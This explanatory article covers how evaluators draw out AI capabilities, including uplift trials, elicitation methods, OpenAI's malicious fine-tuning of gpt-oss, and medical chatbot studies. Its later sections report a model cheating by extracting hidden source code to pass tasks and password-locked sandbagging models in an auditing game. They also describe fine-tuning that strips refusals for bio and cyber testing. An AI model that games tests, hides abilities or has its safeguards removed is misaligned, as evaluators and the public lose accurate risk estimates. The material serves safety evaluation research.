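# Realized and potential capability: how much of an AI model's ability ordinary users draw out

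## What it means to draw out a model's ability

Researchers measure what a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do in two main ways. They give the model a set of tasks and mark its answers, or they give people access to the model and mark the people's answers. The results often differ, even with the same model and the same tasks. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran both kinds of test on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. When they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the full text of the mathematics questions, it did significantly better than online workers who could chat with it before answering, and those workers did significantly better than workers without it. A trial at Oxford found a much wider gap between the model alone and people using it when members of the public asked chatbots for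 medical advice.

### Potential and realized capability

A model's potential capability is how well it can perform with the best possible prompts, tools and sampling (running it repeatedly and picking among the answers). Tests can give only a lower bound on this, because a success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

Step-by-step prompting, for example, has a model write out its reasoning before its answer, which often improves the answer, sometimes by a lot. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper on this technique came 19 months after the paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. During those months, people were using a model that was considerably more capable than they knew.

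Elicitation is the general term for drawing an ability out of a model. It covers prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Much of it is done through a scaffold, software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a plan of work.

Realized capability is the performance that a given group of users gets with the model. It depends as much on the group as on the model, and not only on how much the group already knows. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data and estimated two abilities for each of 667 people, one for answering alone and one for answering with a model. The two were only moderately correlated, and ability at answering alone left at least 38% of the variation in ability with a model unexplained. People who were better at inferring what the model knew did better with it, though they were no better at answering alone.

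Three scores turn these ideas into something testers can measure:

- The standalone score is the model's result when testers give it the whole task directly, with no person in between.
- The assisted score is the result of people who use the model on the same task.
- The unassisted score is the result of comparable people without the model, usually with internet search.

### Uplift and realized share

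Uplift is how much better people do with a model's help than without it. The realized share is their assisted score divided by the model's standalone score, which is its score when testers give it the task directly. This ratio is a useful but nonstandard measure of how close assisted people come to the model's own performance.

Suppose a model scores 90 on a test of 100 questions, and two groups of people take the same test. All the numbers here are invented.

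| Group | Unassisted score | Assisted score | Standalone score | Uplift | Realized share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20 | 50 | 90 | 30 points | 56% |
| Specialists | 80 | 85 | 90 | 5 points | 94% |

The beginners more than double their score with the model's help but still reach only a little over half of the model's own score. Their uplift is large, so the model helps them a great deal, but their realized share is low, so they are also using it badly. The specialists score nearly as high as the model on this test, but they would have done almost as well without it. If the questions were about something dangerous, the beginners would be the harder group to judge, because they already have 30 correct answers they would otherwise lack, and a better user might get 40 more out of the same model.

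Realized share and uplift can both mislead. On a test with four options per question, a person who guesses every answer scores about 25, and so has a realized share of 28% without using the model. The apparent size of an uplift depends on whether it is calculated as a difference or a ratio. Going from 20 to 50 and going from 2 to 5 both multiply the score by two and a half, but the first is a gain of 30 points and the second a gain of 3.

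The word "uplift" has no settled meaning either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute has used the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one version of a model and the next. The word also implies improvement, but people sometimes do worse with a model than without one.

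### Why the standalone score is not a ceiling

A model's standalone score depends on how testers ask the questions, so it is not necessarily the most that any user could get. Chang and colleagues measured it in more than one way. One method, common on public leaderboards, requires the model to reply with a single letter, A to D, often after seeing five sample questions with answers. In another, the model could write as much as it liked, and GPT-4o picked the final answer out of the text. On average, the letter-only score with sample questions differed by 21 percentage points from what people achieved with the model, while the free-text score differed by 10 points.

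On college mathematics, how much of GPT-4o's ability workers drew out depends on how the model itself is tested. Workers who used the model did not score significantly differently from it when it answered with only a letter, but they scored significantly below it when it answered in free text. They therefore realized about all of its ability by the letter-only measure, but left a good part of it unused by the free-text measure.

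The same choice affects a more surprising claim by Riedl and Weidmann, that people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. They report that people alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 39%. They estimate that people gained 24 points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama. But their figures for the models alone probably come from the letter-only method. The gap between the two models is 32 points in these figures, compared with an average of 25 in Chang and colleagues' free-text results. The advantage over GPT-4o alone disappears when it is measured against the free-text score, at least in mathematics.

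Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. If the AI was limited to letter-only answers on these questions too, it might have got some of them right with room to write out its working. That would weaken the finding but probably not remove it. Chang and colleagues saw that users could sometimes recognise mistakes in a model's reasoning, which can let them correct a wrong answer.

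In an older experiment, by comparison, people received fixed advice from an AI, with explanations, and could not reply to it. Riedl and Weidmann applied their analysis to this data and found that people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks were different (judging the sentiment of texts, and logic questions), so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people need some back-and-forth with a model to get past its errors.

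A better scaffold can also beat a standalone score without requiring more skill from the user. In the discussion under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong post, one commenter compared results for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The model solved 67% of the problems with only a command line, against 74% for the better result. The seven-point difference is about a fifth of the problems that the simpler set-up failed, though the commenter cited it to show that scaffolds add little.

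So a realized share can exceed 100%. When it does, the most likely explanation is that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

### What benchmarks and trials can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. It yields a standalone score and has the advantage that testers can rerun it on every new model, but it is a weaker guide to what people will get from the model. In ChatBench, a model's free-text accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people who used the model on that question. If those people had been getting the same answers as the testers, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

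Differences between models also shrank. GPT-4o's 25-point lead over Llama fell to 9 points when workers went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Part of the explanation is that testers paste in the whole question with all its answer options, while users introduce ambiguity when they put it in their own words. Another part is that users catch some of the models' errors, which helped Llama more because it made more of them.

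Measuring uplift requires a randomized controlled trial with human participants. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same tasks and mark the results in the same way. The difference between the groups' average results is the estimate of uplift. For instance, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices (participants with little or no training in the field) who had models with novices who had only the internet. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or better organised to begin with, and a simple comparison of users with non-users would include that advantage in the estimate of uplift.

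A trial can record more than a test score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), participants tried to reproduce the results of scientific papers with and without an AI coding agent. After each attempt, they answered questions about their experience, what had blocked them, and how confident they were in the result. Answers like these can still be informative when a benchmark has become too easy to distinguish between models.

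Keeping the control group away from AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours or swap information with people in the other group. Search engines now show AI-written summaries too, so participants in the reproduction study had to add "-ai" to every Google query to suppress them. If controls do use AI, the two groups become more alike and the trial understates the uplift. A small trial can also miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference.

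Even a clean result applies only to the people, model version and tasks tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, writes in a post on the lessons of a laboratory trial with novices that such a trial measures a model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Participants may be slow to learn how to use the model well, and outside developers may need months to build useful tools on top of it. A trial could therefore understate what people will eventually do with the same model, though METR says that nobody yet knows whether trials understate or overstate real effects. Trials are also slow, and four new frontier models came out while this one was running. Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect, since the trial cost $1.9 million and METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

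When models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, companies could treat the low scores as evidence against serious danger, provided that testers had elicited the models properly. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, and a high score does not show whether a novice could use the knowledge. A trial addresses that question, but it does not by itself give the realized share. Calculating that share also requires running the model alone on the same tasks, as Chang and colleagues did, and a score from a benchmark made of different questions cannot be used instead.

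### Two meanings of "capability overhang"

People who write about AI often use the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what models could do and what anyone gets from them. The metaphor comes from "hardware overhang", an older term for a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software (AI Impacts, *Hardware overhang*). The number of such systems could then grow quickly from one to many.

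In its earlier use, "capability overhang" meant ability that nobody had found yet. Clark (2022) used the term in *Import AI 310*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, when discussing 137 abilities that appear in larger language models and are weak or absent in smaller ones. Researchers knew about these abilities only because someone had built a test for each, and Clark asked about those that nobody had thought to test for. When GPT-4 came out a few months later, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of its abilities, and that the full range of possible misuses was therefore unknown.

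OpenAI has since given the phrase a different meaning. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical person uses them for. *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, compares what the systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. This is broader, since a firm may use a model very well and still earn nothing extra. In both versions, the ability is known and most people leave it unused. OpenAI's main evidence is that heavy users use seven times as much of the models' reasoning as typical users. The company concedes that this is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the true limit of the tools.

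Testers' estimates of a model can still be right if people leave known ability unused, but they are too low if some of its ability is undiscovered. How much ability remains undiscovered is disputed. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies rush to the next model before they have understood the last one, so a model's untapped ability may already be far past a safety threshold by the time the model visibly crosses it.

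One commenter, writing when GPT-5 was current, thought that the undiscovered part of models' ability had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Companies now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success on tasks, and this training draws out much of the ability that is easy to reach. The commenter accepted that models might still have undiscovered ability in messy work where success is hard to check. They also thought it fairly plausible that people could get much more help with biological weapons from existing models with a decent amount of effort, which would make models that anyone can download more dangerous than they seem.

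## How testers estimate what a model can do

A tester who types a question into a chatbot and marks the reply will probably get a result well below the model's potential capability. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The institute gives its testers a checklist that covers standard experimental practices, such as running a pilot study and choosing a baseline, as well as advice on prompts and scaffolds. Testers also report the techniques that failed so that colleagues do not waste time repeating them.

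### Prompts, tools and computing time

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers can add a few solved examples before a question or ask for step-by-step reasoning. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used published results to estimate how much extra training would have matched the improvement from techniques like these. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, solved examples helped a model as much as training it with more than 26 times the computing power. On many tests, step-by-step reasoning helped as much as training with more than 9 times the computing power. Those results come from the era of GPT-3. Companies now train models to reason at length by default, so asking for step-by-step reasoning should add much less today.

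Testers can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a calculator. In an experiment from the same survey, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and three other tools beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power as training the small model.

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the tools. In November 2025 METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but METR estimated it at less than an hour with Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI offers to programmers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks were not identical. METR suspects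 that OpenAI built Codex for a slightly different way of working than METR's tests require. If so, a company's own product is not always the best set-up for finding out what its model can do.

More computing time per answer also helps, up to a point. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt, the most it had ever allowed. The model used them productively, but most of the benefit came within the first 5 million.

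### Many attempts, with the best one kept

A model that fails once may succeed on the tenth try, but testers then need a way to pick out the good answer. One option is to train a second model to rate the answers. Davidson and colleagues found that choosing the best of 100 answers in this way improved results on a mathematics test as much as using more than 26 times the training compute would, though it made answering each question cost about 200 times as much.

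A simpler option is to take the model's most common answer across repeated attempts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it for anyone to download, and found no improvement on two biology tests. This method can correct occasional mistakes, but not ones the model makes most of the time.

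Choosing is unnecessary for tasks where success is obvious. In a common type of hacking exercise, for example, the model either finds a hidden code or does not. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on exercises of professional difficulty and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group searching public software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

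### Removing refusals and training further

A model that refuses every question on a test scores zero, whatever it knows. Testers therefore often use a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, known as a "helpful-only" model. OpenAI gave METR such a version, which it called "railfree", for a 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign (*System Card*, 2026).

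Removing refusals can greatly raise a model's score. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored about 0% because it declined to answer. After Wallace and colleagues retrained it to stop refusing, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The original model never refused their hacking exercises, so removing refusals could not raise its score there.

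The most demanding step is to train the model further on the kind of task in the test. This typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, according to Davidson and colleagues' survey. It makes the result harder to interpret, because training can add an ability as well as reveal one. A model that improves greatly after a single worked example almost certainly had the ability already, but one that needs thousands of examples may have learned something new. This distinction matters less for a risk estimate than whether an attacker could do the same training.

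### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say whether ten extra points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues dealt with this by converting every improvement into training compute, the computing power used to train a model. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain:

*compute-equivalent gain = the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score ÷ the training compute of the model that achieved the score with the technique*

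Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, and 70% when it has a calculator. If the model would have needed five times the training compute to reach 70% without the calculator, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. (The scores are invented.)

Some of the values from the survey are below. Running costs are relative to the same model without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
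|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, less on other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Training to use five tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| A scaffold that plans and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 rated answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
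| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | Unchanged |

Most of these are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The gain is then at least the ratio between the two models' training compute, but it could be much more. They had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall finding that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

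Each figure describes the effect of one technique on one test. The last row therefore doesn't mean that training a model to follow instructions is as useful overall as 3,900 times the compute, which would improve the model at nearly everything.

Newer evidence suggests that many of these techniques now add less. The AI Security Institute still puts the gain at the equivalent of five to twenty times the training compute, but that figure probably comes from the 2023 survey. Wallace and colleagues tried to improve gpt-oss further at hacking exercises by training it on another model's successful solutions and by having it propose several next steps and choose among them. Neither method added more than four percentage points. METR also found that extra tokens had little effect beyond a certain budget.

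These results are in points and hours, so they cannot go in the same table as the older ones. But they come from models that OpenAI had already trained heavily to reason and use tools, so the company had probably made most of the easy gains before testing. That fits the LessWrong commenter's view that reinforcement learning now draws out much of a model's accessible ability. Refusals are an exception, since developers add them on purpose.

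### OpenAI's worst-case study

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users and block requests. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone can then retrain the model, and the company cannot recall it. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argued that how often such a model refuses is a poor measure of the danger, because a determined attacker would remove the refusals first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they tried to do what such an attacker would do.

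The researchers imagined an attacker as a technically skilled group with good data, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of further training. The researchers then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it on relevant problems and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises with a command line and a browser.

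In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data to address that weakness. In cybersecurity, the training helped little. The small gain on professional exercises was within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Browsing hardly helped either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general faults, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, which training on hacking did not fix.

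OpenAI judged the risk mainly by comparing the retrained gpt-oss with other models. It scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on almost every internal test, and the company had already placed o3 below its "High" danger level. It scored close to or slightly above the best downloadable models from other companies. Across four outside biology tests, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available to everyone, but would not advance them much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

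The argument is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The company had little room for error in biology, where it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The comparison with other downloadable models probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same malicious training. Judging each new model against existing ones can still let risk build up, as the researchers warn. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming to matter much.

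Even this study gives only a lower bound on potential capability, because a different attacker might do better. The study used limited training data and simple scaffolds. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and it did not test what would happen if somebody put it back.

### Weak elicitation and broken tests

When a model fails a test, the cause may be the model, the elicitation or the test. Under guidelines from METR (2024), testers try to identify the cause by reading what the model did on each failed attempt.

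Some failures have little to do with ability. The software might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse, or do half the work and suggest that somebody else finish it. METR recommends that testers fix such problems and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures have no obvious remedy, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR advises testers to try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but to count them as failures on the real test. In some cases, a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

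METR also lists signs that a test has gone wrong. If a model often fails easy tasks, the testers have probably elicited its abilities poorly. Widely varying scores on repeated attempts at the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, may point to ambiguous instructions or software that sometimes crashes. At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team tries to find one. METR called these guidelines informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation under them.

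METR's later test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows roughly how much such problems matter. METR read through failed attempts and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Leaving them out raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 attempts as failures because the model had cheated. Counting those as successes too raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the original. METR could still reach a conclusion without settling the exact number, because it thought even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for the catastrophic risks it was considering.

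Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

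### Models that hold back

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do so to avoid restrictions, or because its developer trained it to look harmless. A crude attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model can accidentally have the same effect, if the knowledge remains but no longer shows up in tests.

METR looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by examining the written reasoning in 81 transcripts, partly by hand and partly with another AI model as a monitor. The monitor flagged seven attempts, all of them false alarms. In an earlier trial it had caught 79% of artificial examples. OpenAI assured METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning, though METR did not independently verify this. METR thought serious sandbagging unlikely but described its evidence as weak, partly because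 the model could probably recognize METR's tests.

Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested the detection methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five versions of a Llama model. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could prove the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

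The investigators spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours in which they could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

Training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to testers who only want to know what a model can do, because they can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was lower.

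One reason for caution is that the example had to come from the test in question, since training on other tests did not work. Another is that these models hid their abilities because the researchers had trained them to, which may be easier to undo than a strategy a model has developed for itself. Taylor and colleagues also used tests with clear right answers. On open-ended work, testers may not be able to write a correct example, or even recognise one.

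### When the tests are too easy

Better elicitation can show that a model is more capable than it seemed, but testers also want to show that it is not dangerous. To do that, they need tasks that the model fails even with their best elicitation, and such tasks are running out. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit from the results. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR were warning in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

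Evaluators have responded by relying more on what developers tell them. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests itself, over ten working days. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 largely on one task and on Anthropic's answers. Relying on the developer may well give a better estimate, because a developer knows things about its model that ten days of testing would never reveal. The estimate is also less independent, and in both cases Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

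### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has the most explicit rules on elicitation. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

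Companies that sign the Code must at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for instance by giving it equivalent scaffolds and tools. The European Commission lists this passage among the provisions that apply to models working as agents. Companies should also guard against sandbagging, and the Code mentions prompt engineering, further training and more computing time as possible methods.

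People can disagree about what counts as "realistic." A company could argue that it doesn't need to go as far as Wallace and colleagues did, because few criminals have a training system like OpenAI's. But someone who wants to misuse a downloadable model doesn't have to retrain it themselves if one skilled group does so and shares the result, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many such models.

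OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses this distinction. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, which they would not otherwise have had, in creating known biological threats. The higher Critical level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, testers should approximate the most that attackers could draw out of the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testing should also include further training. The High level therefore combines an unskilled user with skilled elicitation. In cybersecurity, the assumed user is skilled too, because Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers.

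Anthropic has separate thresholds for models that can help with existing types of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with new ones (CB-2). In its system card, the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as meeting the first threshold but not the second, partly because the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 described the user behind the lower threshold as somebody with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. They also told testers to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the model. For risks from automated AI research, the relevant user is Anthropic itself, and the company asks whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of the company's work.

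Google DeepMind defines users by their resources. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the warning level for chemical, biological and similar weapons is reached when a model gives significant help to actors with low to medium resources. This category could include a small group with some training, so it is broader than OpenAI's "novice" category.

Testers can imitate a skilled person preparing a model for misuse by testing the model alone, but this doesn't show how well a novice could follow its advice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes uplift trials that test this by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack.

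## How medical knowledge is lost between a chatbot and its user

Medicine is a good field for studying how much of a model's knowledge untrained people can use. Researchers can publish the questions, answers and conversations, which they often cannot do in research on weapons, and many people already ask chatbots about their health. The most detailed evidence comes from a trial at the University of Oxford. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not, and both groups with the chatbots on their own.

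### The Oxford trial

The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. For each scenario, participants said what kind of care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they considered relevant.

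Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the key.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group with no chatbot. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. To score the models on their own, they also gave each one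 the full text of every scenario and asked it the same questions, 60 times per scenario.

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, so the realized share was at most about 36%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. These figures imply that the control group succeeded somewhat less than half the time, and that the uplift from having a chatbot was roughly minus 13 percentage points.

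The gap between the models and their users was smaller for choosing the level of care. The models alone chose the right level 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fits the results on naming conditions better than those on choosing a level of care, which the models got wrong in over 40% of cases even without users involved. For a patient, deciding whether to call an ambulance probably matters more than knowing the name of the condition.

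### Two places where the answer gets lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. This gives a third measurement, between the model's performance alone and the user's final written answer.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a user, at any point | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
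| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the user. At least another 31 were lost between the conversation and the user's answer. So when GPT-4o did mention a relevant condition, at most about half of its users named one in their answer.

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when given the full scenario, but it mentioned a relevant condition to users slightly more often than the other two. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions on average, though the difference from Llama's users was within the margin of error.

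Some of the drop between the rows comes from how the researchers counted. A conversation passed if the model mentioned one relevant condition, even among several wrong ones, whereas users listed only 1.33 conditions on average and so had fewer chances to be right. The standalone score may also be inflated, because the question asked for all relevant conditions and wrong ones carried no penalty, so a model could do well by giving a long list. The realized share of 36% therefore probably understates how much of the models' knowledge reached people, although a long list is not much use to a patient.

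### What users left out

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did.

Bean and colleagues note that one user with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which may point towards gallstones. Other users mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's likely replies.

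Nine conversations out of 30 is close to the share of all conversations in which no relevant condition came up, about 31%, but the sample is too small to draw conclusions from the match. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two of them focused on a single non-central term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two cases the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

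It can be hard to tell whether the user or the model was at fault. Two people given the headache scenario, which describes bleeding around the brain, sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, advice that could do real harm. The sudden onset was an important clue, but the symptoms both users mentioned were already alarming, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

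A later experiment at Google tested whether chatbots do better when they ask such questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version answered health questions and let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these worked from the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical history, and two chose their own questions.

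The researchers compared the chatbot's top five diagnoses with the ones participants said they had received from a clinician. All four versions that interviewed the user did significantly better than the version that let the user lead, with accuracy 27.6% higher on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with questions the chatbot chose itself, which was not a significant difference. So much of the information that users fail to give a chatbot seems to be recoverable without training them, because the chatbot can ask for it.

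This result is limited because only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the researchers relied on their word for it. Google was also testing its own system. The experiment assessed the chatbot's list, not what users believed or did after reading it, so it doesn't show how much knowledge is lost between the chatbot's answer and the user.

Newer chatbots also have trouble with missing information. The Nightly reported on another study in which versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok tended to jump to conclusions when they had limited details of a patient's case, and they were wrong 80% of the time. They performed well with more complete information.

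### Why users passed over right answers

In the Oxford trial, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. If users had picked from the suggestions at random, they would have been right nearly as often, so they could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Part of the problem may be that chatbot answers all look good to people without medical training. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated several chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots in accuracy, completeness and potential for harm, while the laypeople rated them all favourably and about equally. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate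 and complete. The lay sample was very small, with an average age of about 25, but the result fits what happened at Oxford.

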